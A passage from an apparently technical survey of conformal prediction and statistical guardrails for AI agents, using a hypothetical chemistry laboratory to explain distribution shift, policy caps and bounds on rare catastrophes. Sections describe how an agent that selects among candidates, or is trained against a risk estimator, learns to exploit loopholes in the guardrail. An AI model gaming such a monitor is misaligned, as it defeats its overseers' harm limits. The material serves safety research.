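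A Bayesian predictor also has difficulty if every theory on its list assumes that the reagent never changes. Suppose the theory that the reagent is pure starts with weight 0.9 and the theory that it contains metal starts with weight 0.1, and the laboratory then carries out 100 steps without harm. The metal theory's weight falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. If the metal then arrives, that weight takes about 38 more steps on average to rise back above the plausible set's cut-off of 0.0005, and about 12 of those steps would burst the flask. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Bengio and colleagues, which assumes that the true theory is on the list. Here the true theory is that the reagent was pure and then changed, so for the theorem to apply, the list would have to include theories with a change of supply.

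Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show the same failure in a simulated car. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives and then added a slippery zone in which the car went 1.5 times as fast as in training. One existing safety method trains several predictors and becomes cautious when their predictions differ. The predictions were as close to one another inside the zone as outside it, but all were wrong, and the car hit an obstacle. A second method compares the safety estimate with a target computed from the same world model. Its warning signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, and this car crashed too.

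The difference between the predicted and observed states rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. Any method that handles changed consequences needs a signal like this, which only outcomes under the new conditions can provide.

### Trusting recent data more

If conditions change gradually, recent outcomes are the most informative. Barber and colleagues give each calibration case a weight that the user fixes in advance, such as ρ to the power of the case's age in steps, with ρ a little below 1. The threshold calculation is the same as before. Unlike likelihood ratios, these weights don't require a description of the shift, and they apply even when the consequences of actions change. If the data are exchangeable, the full guarantee still holds.

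If the cases are independent and the distribution moves by at most ε in total variation at each step, coverage falls short of the target by at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, that is two percentage points. If the distribution changed only once, k steps ago, the shortfall is at most ρᵏ. With the same ρ, this bound is about 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300, so it is weak soon after a change.

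Barber and colleagues tested conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target. In simulations where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly twice, ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.5% of cases and the weighted version covered 88.4%. On two and a half years of Australian electricity data, ordinary coverage was 85.2% and weighted coverage was 89.0%. When they shuffled the electricity records, which makes them exchangeable, ordinary coverage rose to 89.9%.

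Old data are hard to discount when harms are rare. With ρ = 0.99, the calibration cases have a combined weight of at most 99, so the new case has at least 1% of the total weight. Any target error rate below 1% then gives an infinite threshold, however long the log is. A target of 0.1% needs ρ of at least 0.999. To keep the drift penalty below 0.1% as well, the distribution must move by no more than 0.00005 percentage points per step. In general, keeping the penalty below the target requires drift per step below about half the square of the target.

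Another approach is to prepare for the worst shift of a given size. Cauchois and colleagues, as described by Gibbs and Candès, build prediction sets that stay valid for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. In the simplest version, which uses total variation as the distance, owners who want a 5% error rate and expect a shift of at most two percentage points calibrate at 3%. With a target of 0.59%, allowing for even a one-point shift would mean calibrating at a negative error rate, which is impossible. A limit on the likelihood ratio suits rare harms better. If the owners can argue that no kind of step will become more than twice as common, and that the consequences of each kind will stay the same, the harm rate can at most double, to 1.18%.

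The owners must base the size of the allowance on what they know about the laboratory, because they have no data from the future. Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a case from an entirely new distribution.

### Learning from errors as they happen

An online method adjusts itself after each outcome, so it doesn't need to know in advance what will change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start with the target error rate α and use a working value αₜ at step t. After each outcome they set

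αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working value by 0.0045, which widens later sets, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one set in ten misses.

The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If the working value falls below zero, the method returns every possible outcome, so it can't miss, and the value rises again. For similar reasons, the value can't rise far above 1. The sum of the adjustments is therefore bounded, and over T steps the share of misses must lie within (max(α, 1 − α) + γ)/(Tγ) of the target. With the figures above, this bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and one point after about 18,000.

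Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share price volatility. For Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to 90%. Their guarantee is for average coverage over a long period, so a method could satisfy it by returning very wide sets in some weeks and very narrow ones in others. They also proved that coverage stays near the target at most individual steps, but only under strong assumptions, such as knowing the size of the shift. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes these assumptions.

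*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of update directly to decisions, without building prediction sets. Suppose the guardrail allows a step when its harm score is below λ. Let ε now be the tolerated harm rate, and let the loss be 1 if an allowed step causes harm and 0 otherwise. After each proposal, λ changes by η(ε − loss), where η is the step size. If λ starts at 0.08, η is 0.02 and ε is 0.1%, each allowed step that causes harm lowers λ by almost 0.02, and every other proposal raises it by 0.00002.

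Lekeufack and colleagues prove a limit on the average loss up to any time t. It requires some setting that is sure to be safe, possibly after a delay of K steps. In the laboratory, that setting is a cut-off of zero, which blocks everything, and K is 1. The limit is

average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t

where λ₁ is the starting value and λ_safe the safe one. Here the second term amounts to five accidents in total, so 10,000 proposals can lead to at most 15 accidents, ten from the target and five from the adjustment. The bound is not a matter of probability. It holds whatever the supplier delivers, and even if an adversary chooses every step, as long as blocking a step causes no harm.

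The method gets this strength by counting accidents that have already happened. If the metal arrives overnight, up to five flasks may burst in quick succession before the guardrail blocks everything. A step size of 0.08 reduces that to two, but then a single accident stops nearly all work, and the cut-off needs about 1,000 proposals to recover. The controller also loosens the guardrail as long as nothing goes wrong, so the harm rate will tend to rise to whatever the owners tolerate. That may be acceptable for burst flasks, but not for a harm that must never happen.

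Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy campus, using recorded pedestrian movements. It crossed faster than a robot that used adaptive conformal prediction sets, and it didn't collide with anyone when the step size was large enough. With a step size near zero, it adapted too slowly and hit people.

### Using forecast errors as an early warning

A laboratory can learn from forecast errors as well as accidents, because each step produces a temperature reading and a forecast can be several degrees wrong without causing harm. Cao and Bansal use such errors to adjust a safety filter, which hands control to a backup policy when the predicted next state looks too dangerous. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent prediction errors into a radius, and the filter judges the most dangerous state within that radius of the prediction. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, the radius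 widened, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

They also replayed recorded movements of a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images reached the world model ten frames late, their method prevented twice as many failures as the best rival. In simulation, a rival that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe failed less often under changed conditions, but it often stalled before finishing the task.

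Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem only loosely limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real arm, the fraction of steps where this happens can be as high as 0.45 + 17/T, where T is the number of steps in the run, and this limit holds with only 75% confidence. The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may fail once the filter starts to intervene.

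Forecast errors can also show that the calibration is out of date. Barber and colleagues cite work by Vovk and others that uses conformal scores to test exchangeability as data arrive, by betting against it. If the steps are exchangeable, each new error has a one in ten chance of ranking among the largest tenth of errors so far. A fair bet multiplies an imaginary stake by 5 when that happens and by 5/9 when it doesn't. By Ville's inequality, the stake has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever growing a thousandfold while the steps remain exchangeable. If the new reagent puts half of the errors in the largest tenth, the stake will typically grow that much in about 14 steps.

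The owners could start a fresh bet every morning, stop the robots whenever one pays off, and run a new trial. This would catch the metal before any accident only if the metal disturbs the temperature of ordinary steps. A contaminant that has no effect until the flask passes 80 °C would give no warning.

### Replacing the agent

Owners cause some shifts themselves, for example by replacing the agent. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. A laboratory that always switched to the leading model would have had to recalibrate each time. At 2,000 trial steps per calibration, its robots would have averaged about 40 trial steps a day behind the blast shield.

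Replacing the predictor takes much less work. The robots carried out every proposed step in the trial, so the log contains the outcome of each one, regardless of its score. The owners can run the new predictor on the same 2,000 steps and choose a new threshold without repeating any chemistry, provided those steps were not in the new predictor's training data.

A new agent proposes a different mix of steps, including some with no outcomes in the old log. The owners can have it propose a few thousand steps without carrying them out, use these to estimate the likelihood ratios, and reweight the old trial. This works for familiar steps that the new agent proposes more often. A more capable agent is likely to be worth buying for the reactions that the old one never tried, and the laboratory needs a new trial for those.

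## What happens when the agent chooses its actions using the calibrated predictor?

A calibrated guardrail can fail even if the reagents, the agent and the predictor are the same as during calibration, simply because the agent sees which steps the guardrail passes and picks among them.

Suppose the agent drafts 100 candidate steps for each flask, the guardrail checks them all, and the robots carry out one. Suppose also that each candidate independently has a 1% chance of being a harmful step that the guardrail wrongly passes. The chance that at least one of the 100 is such a step is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

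If the guardrail passes most candidates and the agent picks one of them at random, the flask bursts only about 1% of the time. If the agent instead picks the step with the highest expected yield, and the most dangerous reactions yield the most, the flask bursts about 63% of the time, even though the guardrail is just as accurate on the average candidate. A goal that favours harmful steps is enough to cause this, even if the agent doesn't intend harm.

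Choosing among 100 candidates makes a wrongly passed step at most 100 times as likely, whether or not the candidates are independent. The owners could therefore multiply their limit by the number of candidates. With ten candidates per flask, the 0.59% limit from the 2,000-step trial becomes 5.9%. To keep the harm rate below 1% with 100 candidates, they would need a limit of 0.01% per candidate, which requires about 30,000 trial steps with no harmful step passed.

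Picking the candidate with the lowest harm score helps less than it seems to. Suppose 100 candidates each have a true harm probability of 2%, and their scores are normally distributed around 2% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The lowest score will average about 0.75%. Each score is right on average, but choosing the lowest favors underestimates. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Conformal Policy Control* adds that the errors grow when an agent keeps learning, because the agent moves towards steps for which it has little data.

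If the agent is fixed, the owners can avoid the problem by running the trial on the steps it finally selects, so that the binomial limit applies to those steps. This stops working when the agent learns from the log, and logs are often kept for that purpose.

### When the log shapes the next step

Suppose the laboratory is looking for a better catalyst. It has logged 99 recipes and their yields, trained a model on them, and now lets the agent use the model to propose recipe 100. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. The distribution of yields for any given recipe is unchanged, but the choice of recipe depends on the data the owners want to use for calibration.

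The weighted conformal method for ordinary covariate shift assumes that the new mix of steps was chosen independently of the calibration cases. Here the agent's choice of steps depends on those cases. If a faulty reading in the log made one hot recipe look excellent, the agent will propose something similar, and the model's forecast for that proposal will probably be too high.

Fannjiang and colleagues correct for this by imagining a swap between the new case and each logged case. To decide whether a particular yield, say 70%, belongs in the prediction set for the new recipe, the procedure

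1. removes one logged recipe from the data and puts the new recipe in its place, with an assumed yield of 70%,
2. retrains the model on the altered data,
3. works out how likely the agent would have been to propose the removed recipe if it had used this model, and divides by how likely that recipe was in the original sampling,
4. repeats this for every logged recipe, which gives each one a weight, and
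5. includes 70% in the set if the new recipe's score is no higher than the weighted threshold.

The coverage guarantee holds for any model and any number of logged cases, but it is still marginal. The agent can use the log in any way that doesn't depend on the order of the cases.

The retraining takes a lot of compute. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, give a formula for the number of models. With 99 logged recipes and 50 possible yields to test, the formula gives 5,000 models for one new recipe. Some simple models, such as ridge regression, have a formula that covers every possible yield at once, which reduces the number to 100.

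### Many rounds of feedback

After recipe 100, the agent adds the result to its data and proposes recipe 101, so each choice depends on all the earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues prove that conformal prediction can, in theory, handle this and any other pattern of dependence that has a probability density. Their argument uses the probability of every order in which the cases could have occurred:

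weight of case i = (total probability of the orders in which i comes last) / (total probability of all orders)

Suppose there are only two cases, and the agent chose A and then B. It had a 0.6 chance of choosing A first and, after seeing the outcome, a 0.4 chance of choosing B, so the probability of this order is 0.24. In the reverse order, it would have had a 0.2 chance of choosing B first and then a 0.3 chance of choosing A, which gives 0.06. Given the two cases but not their order, the probability that A came last is 0.06/0.30, or 20%, so A gets a weight of 20% and B gets 80%. If the cases were exchangeable, both orders would be equally probable and each case would get 50%, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

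The probabilities of the outcomes cancel because they are the same in every order. Only the agent's choice probabilities remain, and the owners can compute those if they control the agent. The calculation is difficult because the number of orders grows quickly with each recipe the agent chooses. With 99 recipes drawn at random, it has 100 terms after the agent chooses one recipe, 10,100 after two, and about 11 billion after five.

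Prinster and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut that keeps only the agent's most recent choices in the formula. If it keeps the last two, the formula needs about 10,700 terms in the fifth round. The shortcut gives up the exact guarantee, so they tested it on simulated protein design. Starting from 32 measured proteins, an agent proposed five more, one at a time, favouring those its model predicted would glow most brightly. Over 1,000 repetitions, the shortcut kept coverage above the target in all five rounds, while the one-round method fell below it in rounds two to four.

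Over ten rounds with a neural network as the model, versions that used the last three or four choices also kept their coverage, but some prediction ranges were infinite. Prinster and colleagues read this as a sign that the agent was moving too far from its data for any method to give informative ranges. A laboratory that wants to make progress therefore needs a way to decide how far from the data the agent may move.

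### Using the guarantee to pick the agent

*Conformal Policy Control* explains why an agent's owners cannot reliably choose a safe version of it by preparing several, from cautious to bold, estimating the harm rate of each from the existing log, and deploying the boldest one that looks safe. In this literature, a policy gives a probability for each action in each situation. The methods for feedback covariate shift give a valid guarantee for actions from a policy fixed in advance, even one that learns. If the owners use those guarantees to select the policy, the selection adds a dependence on the data that the weights do not include.

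The bias is worst for the boldest agents. Owners estimate these agents' harm rates by reweighting a log in which the steps the agents favour are rare, so the estimates depend on few cases. If reweighting leaves an effective sample of 75 cases and the true harm rate is 2%, the estimated rate will be zero about 22% of the time. An owner who compares many bold versions is therefore likely to find one that looks perfectly safe.

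Learn Then Test solves a similar problem for guardrail settings, but it assumes independent cases from one distribution. Here every version of the agent would produce a different distribution of steps.

### Capping how far the new agent can move

The method in *Conformal Policy Control* makes the selection part of the calibration. It needs an old policy that is already known to be safe enough and a new policy that someone has optimised for performance. It then limits how much more often the new policy may take an action than the old one did. For a cap c, an action a and a situation x, the capped policy is

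P_capped(a | x) = min(P_new(a | x), c × P_old(a | x)) / ψ

where ψ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A very small cap gives back the old policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

Suppose the laboratory's agents choose among three kinds of step. Dilute steps never cause harm, warm steps cause harm 0.5% of the time, and steps with concentrated peroxide cause harm 10% of the time. The old agent chose dilute steps 90% of the time, warm steps 9% and peroxide steps 1%. The new agent, trained for yield, would choose them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. In the old agent's log of 2,000 steps, one of the 180 warm steps and two of the 20 peroxide steps caused harm.

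| Cap | Dilute steps | Warm steps | Peroxide steps | True harm rate | Estimate from the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.15% | 0.20% |
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 3% | 0.48% | 0.67% |
| 3 | 40% | 54% | 6% | 0.87% | 1.20% |
| 5 | 36% | 55% | 9% | 1.18% | 1.66% |
| None | 20% | 30% | 50% | 5.15% | 7.48% |

The owners can't see the true harm rates, so they calibrate the cap from the last column:

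1. Start with the smallest cap.
2. Weight each logged step by its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the old one. At a cap of 3, a peroxide step has a weight of 0.06/0.01, or 6.
3. Add one imaginary step that causes harm and has the largest weight any new step could have. This allows for the unknown outcome of the next step, as the extra loss does in conformal risk control.
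4. Compute the weighted harm rate. If it is within the tolerance α, try the next cap. Stop at the first one that fails, and use the last one that passed.

With α = 1.3%, the owners would choose a cap of 3. They work upwards from the most cautious setting because a less cautious one might look safe by luck after a more cautious one had failed.

At deployment, the system uses rejection sampling to draw steps from the capped policy. The new agent drafts a step, and a separate program accepts it with probability min(1, c × P_old/P_new). If the program rejects the draft, the agent drafts again. With a cap of 3, the program accepts every dilute step, 90% of warm steps and 6% of peroxide steps. It accepts half of all drafts, so each flask needs two drafts on average. Rejected drafts use only computing time, and the owners can change α later without retraining either agent.

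### What the theorem guarantees

The expected loss of the capped policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss. The quantity ε measures stability: it is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one case in the data is replaced by another. If B = 1, α = 1.3% and ε = 1%, the limit is about 2.3%.

For rare harms, the extra term can easily be larger than α. Most logged steps caused no harm, and replacing one of them hardly moves the cap, which keeps the average change down. But replacing one of the few accidents can move the cap a lot. With a finer list of caps, the log above would give a cap of about 3.5, or about 5.6 if one of the two peroxide steps had not caused an accident. The theorem does not supply the value of ε, so the owners would have to argue that it is small.

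The theorem also assumes exact weights. In practice, the method estimates the largest possible weight from a sample of drafts. When several earlier agents have contributed to the log, it treats all the cases as if they came from a mixture of those agents. The guarantee does not cover the resulting errors. Like the 0.35% figure for the laboratory's guardrail, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

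### The experiments

The first of the paper's three main experiments tested a related rule for settings that change the loss directly. The task was to filter false claims out of medical answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A stricter filter doesn't always lower the share of remaining claims that are false, so ordinary conformal risk control doesn't apply. Over 25 random splits, the rule kept the average share of false claims at or below each target. It retained at least as many true claims as Learn Then Test, and often many more.

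In the second experiment, an agent using the cap repeatedly chose which record to add to its training data, preferring those its model was least certain about. An artificial rule made some records off limits, mostly unusual ones of the kind the agent preferred. On three datasets, about robot arms, aerofoil noise and healthcare use, the cap held the rate of forbidden choices at the 20% target. In some cases the capped agent's model ended up more accurate than the uncapped agent's.

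In the third, a small language model with 14 million parameters designed sequences of 32 symbols, scored by a synthetic function that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without a cap, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. The cap limited it, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the agent wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences. Another test compared the cap with a standard method for avoiding forbidden regions, on a two-dimensional optimisation problem with a 40% tolerance. The standard method exceeded the tolerance at all three settings tried, while the cap kept violations well below it.

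These results are good evidence that the cap can control a common kind of failure while an agent learns. They are weaker evidence that it can control burst flasks, because a violation in these tests was a wasted attempt. The tolerances were also between 20% and more than 60%, so a log contains plenty of failures to learn from.

### What the owners must already know

The method starts from a policy whose true harm rate is at most α. The laboratory could use its current agent if a trial had shown that it was safe enough. As with ordinary reweighting, the method can make the current agent's rare steps more common, but it cannot certify steps that agent never took.

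The owners also need the probability of each action under both policies. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, so they can calculate the probability of a command that it writes directly. If the agent reasons at length before it issues a command, they would have to sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to the command, and there are far too many to add up. The owners could estimate the ratio of the two probabilities instead, but the guarantee would no longer hold because of the estimation error.

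The environment must stay the same, both in the situations that arise and in the chance that a given step does harm. The loss must also have an upper limit, which it does when harm is a yes-or-no outcome.

### A guarantee for the owners' own log

Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim for a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence rather than on average over logs. The agent learns in rounds, and in each one its owners choose a policy from a finite list, such as versions of the agent that take more or less risk. In every round, the chosen policy's risk should exceed α with probability at most δ.

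Guo and colleagues also compute the weights differently. They make a table with a row for each round's policy and a column for each case, where each entry is the probability that the policy gives to the case. They then use the Sinkhorn algorithm, which rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1, and take the weights from the last row. This avoids listing all the possible orders, but it is an approximation. For cases A and B above, if the agent's policies are taken as fixed, this method gives A a weight of 33%, compared with the exact 20%. Guo and colleagues report that the error was small in their own tests.

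One method for choosing a policy from a list starts by estimating how far too low the risk estimates could be across the whole list at once. It multiplies each case's contribution to the error by a random number from a bell curve, adds up the results for each policy, and records the largest total. It repeats this many times and sets the safety margin at the value that a fraction 1 − δ of the totals stay below. A policy counts as safe if its estimated risk plus the margin is at most α. If none qualifies, the agent falls back on a policy already known to be safe. Because one margin covers the whole list, the agent's owners can pick whichever qualifying policy performs best.

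The confidence statement is asymptotic. The chance of failure approaches δ or less as the number of rounds grows, but there is no guarantee for a log of a particular size. For a single fixed guardrail that let through six harms in 2,000 steps, the calculation gives an upper limit on the harm rate of about 0.57%, slightly below the exact binomial limit of 0.59%. The proof also requires that every policy give every action at least some minimum probability, and that the learning process stabilize over time.

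Two of the four experiments involved an agent that learned from its own choices. In breast cancer diagnosis, the agent started with 50 cases and gained 20 per round, and the goal was to miss at most 4% of cancers. The version that controls average risk stayed below this limit from the start, whereas rival methods needed more data to reach it. In a stock-picking task, the limit was a 10% chance of choosing the worst option. The version with the safety margin had the lowest risk of the methods tested on both tasks. In the other two experiments, question answering with fixed versions of a language model and the filtering of medical claims, the agent's actions did not affect later data. Learn Then Test also met the confidence target over 1,000 random splits of the medical claims, but it discarded more true claims.

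### When other people react to the agent

All these methods assume that the world responds to a given action as it did before. A pedestrian who sees a car speeding up may wait instead of crossing, so recordings made around a slow car don't show how people behave around a fast one. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a circular dependence in which the car's plan depends on how far the pedestrian might stray from the forecast, and that distance depends on the car's plan.

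An agent can break the circular dependence between its plan and its calibration data by changing the plan a little at a time. Suppose a car starts with a plan known to be safe, which stays at least 2 metres from the pedestrian's forecast path. The car drives this plan many times, and conformal prediction on the recorded paths shows that a radius of 1.2 metres would have been enough. The car can't switch straight to 1.2 metres, because driving closer may change what the pedestrian does.

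The method therefore adds a margin for the change of plan. Suppose that changing the car's acceleration by 1 metre per second squared moves the pedestrian by at most 0.5 metres. If the new plan differs from the old one by at most 0.6 metres per second squared at any moment, the pedestrian's path can shift by at most 0.3 metres, so adding 0.3 metres to the old radius, for a total of 1.5 metres, is safe. The radius and the plan have to be worked out together, because a smaller radius lets the car change its plan more, which in turn requires a larger margin. The car then drives the new plan, collects new recordings, and repeats the process. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call the added margin adversarially robust conformal prediction, because it treats the pedestrian's reaction as the worst disturbance of a given size. They also give conditions under which the plans and radii stop changing,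 and test the method on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter.

The guarantee holds in every round, with a stated confidence over that round's recordings. At 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 150 drives per round for a 10% error rate and about 1.5 million for a 0.1% error rate.

The 0.5-metre figure is the weak point because it has to hold for every pedestrian and every change of plan, which recordings of a few plans can't establish. It is especially doubtful when people make sudden decisions, such as stepping off the kerb once a car seems slow enough.

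### An agent trained against the risk estimate

Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper on Bayesian harm bounds left open a harder case, in which the agent that proposes actions learns to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Training selects repeatedly, so if it rewards the agent for steps that both achieve its goal and get past the guardrail, it will favour steps that the estimator rates as less risky than they are.

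Recalibration helps only while the agent stays the same. A new trial of the frozen agent gives a valid binomial confidence bound, but that bound no longer applies after further training against the guardrail. The trial is also uninformative if the agent behaves differently in deployment.

A cap on the likelihood ratio offers some protection without relying on the predictor. In the laboratory example, a cap of 3 is divided by ψ, which is 0.5, so the new agent can take any step at most six times as often as the old one. Its harm rate is therefore at most six times the old agent's, even if training has led it to every harmful step the predictor misses. The old agent had three accidents in 2,000 steps, so with 95% confidence its harm rate is at most 0.39% and the new agent's is at most about 2.3%.

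This limit still requires a stable environment, correct action probabilities and a sampling program that the agent can't influence. It also covers only one step at a time, because the ratios multiply across the steps of a plan.

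## Can calibration data bound a catastrophe that has never happened?

So far, every bound on the laboratory's harm rate has come from counting burst flasks, which the owners can tolerate behind a blast shield. They can't collect examples of explosions that breach the shield and kill people in the building. Their log contains no such explosion, and they want to know how much they can conclude from that.

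### How far a clean log goes

If each step independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, n steps pass without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The binomial upper limit on p at confidence 1 − δ is the value that makes this probability equal δ, or 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence, the limit is about 3/n. A 2,000-step trial without a catastrophe therefore gives an upper limit of 0.15%, and lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million steps without a catastrophe. At 99% confidence, the one-in-a-million limit takes 4.6 million. If one catastrophe occurs during the trial, reaching that limit at 95% confidence takes about 4.7 million steps.

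To bound a one-in-a-million risk per step, conformal methods need about a million calibration steps, because with n steps their prediction sets contain every outcome when α is below 1/(n + 1). This is fewer than a high-confidence PAC bound needs, because the conformal guarantee is weaker and holds only on average over calibration sets. If the true risk were three in a million, about one laboratory in twenty would still see no failures in a million steps.

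The trial is also dangerous. If the risk is one in a million per step, a three-million-step trial has a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. For a 90% chance of finishing without one, the true risk would have to be about 30 times lower than the one the owners are trying to certify.

### Small risks over many actions

A limit on the risk per step is not very informative until the owners multiply it by the number of steps they will run. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe if the true risk equals the limit.

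| Limit per step | Clean steps needed, at 95% confidence | Chance of a catastrophe in 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 39% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.5% |

To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1% over 50,000 steps, the owners need to limit the risk per step to about two in ten million. Showing this takes 15 million steps without a catastrophe, 300 times as many as they plan to run. At 100 steps a day, the trial would last about 400 years.

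A widely used AI system can quickly handle enough queries to make a rare failure likely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It would produce one harmful output a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day would be about 63%.

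### An old problem in aircraft software

Engineers have faced the same problem in aviation. Safety targets there limit catastrophic failures to around one per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that statistical testing could not show that life-critical software was that reliable.

They also rejected the popular remedy of running several separately written programs and taking the majority output. Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent, and 6,000 failure-free trials would be enough to test both barriers separately. But the owners would have to show that the failures are independent, and showing this at a joint rate of one in a million again takes millions of trials. In the laboratory, a contaminated reagent could make the guardrail and the temperature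 controller fail at once.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian reasoning. If we know nothing about the failure rate at the start and give every value equal weight, then after n clean steps the probability that the next m will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Even a long clean record therefore gives only about even odds of another record of the same length. After 2,000 clean steps, the chance of 50,000 more is 3.8%.

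Owners who want a limit much lower than 3/n have to add an assumption. The available methods add different assumptions, some of which are easier to defend than others.

### Extrapolating from large errors to larger ones

A laboratory with no catastrophes in its log still has large and small forecast errors. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, uses the pattern among the large ones to estimate how often still larger ones occur. Above a high threshold u, the upper tail of most well-known distributions approximately follows a formula called the generalised Pareto distribution:

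P(score > y) ≈ P(score > u) × (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes the typical size of the excess over u, and the shape ξ describes how heavy the tail is. A positive ξ means very large values are relatively common, and a negative ξ means the values have an upper limit.

The extreme conformal prediction method of Pasche and colleagues fits this formula to the largest 5% of the calibration scores and uses the fit to set a finite threshold where the ordinary method would give an infinite one. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 trial steps have temperature forecasts that were wrong by more than 8 °C, and the fitted scale is 2 °C. For a tolerated error rate of one in 10,000, the threshold is 20 °C if ξ is 0, 25 °C if it is 0.1 and 44 °C if it is 0.3. With 100 large errors, the standard error of ξ is about 0.11, so the data are barely enough to distinguish these values.

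To allow for error in estimating the threshold, Pasche and colleagues split α in half and use the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold instead of the best estimate. The interval misses the true threshold with probability at most α/2, and a new score exceeds the true threshold with probability at most α/2, so the total error stays within α if the interval is valid.

Pasche and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and error rates from one in 1,000 down to one in 100,000. The plain estimate often covered too few cases when the calibration set was small. When the underlying predictions were perfect, the most cautious type of interval met the target on average in every scenario. With a neural network's predictions, it fell slightly short in one scenario, at an error rate of one in 100,000. With 1,000 calibration cases, only 50 scores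 determine the tail, and at the lowest error rate the calculation broke down numerically in up to 85% of repetitions. They recommend switching to a resampling method when this happens.

They also forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern, which has caused expensive floods. They calibrated on ten years of daily records and tested on the next 38 years. At 99.99% coverage, the ordinary method returned infinite ranges. Their method returned finite ranges and met the target with every forecasting model they tried.

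This is encouraging, but 38 years is only about 13,900 days, and a correct method would miss 1.4 times on average over that period. Even a record with no misses would only support an upper limit of 0.022% on the miss rate, about twice the target. The test also excluded records after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed markedly.

Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, and that no method can bound quantiles beyond the data without further assumptions. In their review, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) attribute this limit to the absence of information in regions without data.

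The added assumption is that the largest errors follow the same pattern as the fairly large ones. This is plausible for river flow, because another day of heavy rain just adds more water. It is less reliable for chemistry. If a second reaction starts at 150 °C and releases gas, errors measured in cooler flasks would not reveal it, however well the formula fits them.

### Near-misses

Near-misses are more common than catastrophes, and it is tempting to use them as a substitute. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 trial steps pushed the pressure above half of what the blast shield can withstand, and none of them breached it. If every catastrophe must pass through such a near-miss, then

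P(catastrophe) = P(near-miss) × P(catastrophe | near-miss)

The owners can bound each factor at 97.5% confidence, so that both bounds hold together at 95%. At most 2.7% of steps are near-misses, and at most 8.8% of near-misses become catastrophes. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 0.24% on the catastrophe rate per step, which is looser than the 0.15% obtained directly from 2,000 steps without a catastrophe.

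Near-misses help if the owners can produce them on purpose. If they create 3,000 in a remote bunker without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the chance that a near-miss becomes a catastrophe falls to 0.12%, and the bound on the chance of a catastrophe per step falls to about one in 30,000. Reaching the same bound with ordinary steps would take about 90,000 of them.

This saving depends on two claims about the laboratory. Deliberate near-misses must resemble accidental ones, and catastrophe must be impossible without high pressure, which would be false if, for example, a toxic gas could escape at normal pressure. Engineers can sometimes argue convincingly for both claims when the physics is well understood. The 3,000 experiments cannot establish the second claim, because they all started from high pressure.

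### Rare outputs of a language model

Part of the risk comes from the agent itself. If the agent is a language model, its choice of words is random, and anyone with access to the model can calculate the probability of a particular text. Researchers can use these probabilities to study outputs that are too rare to find by ordinary sampling.

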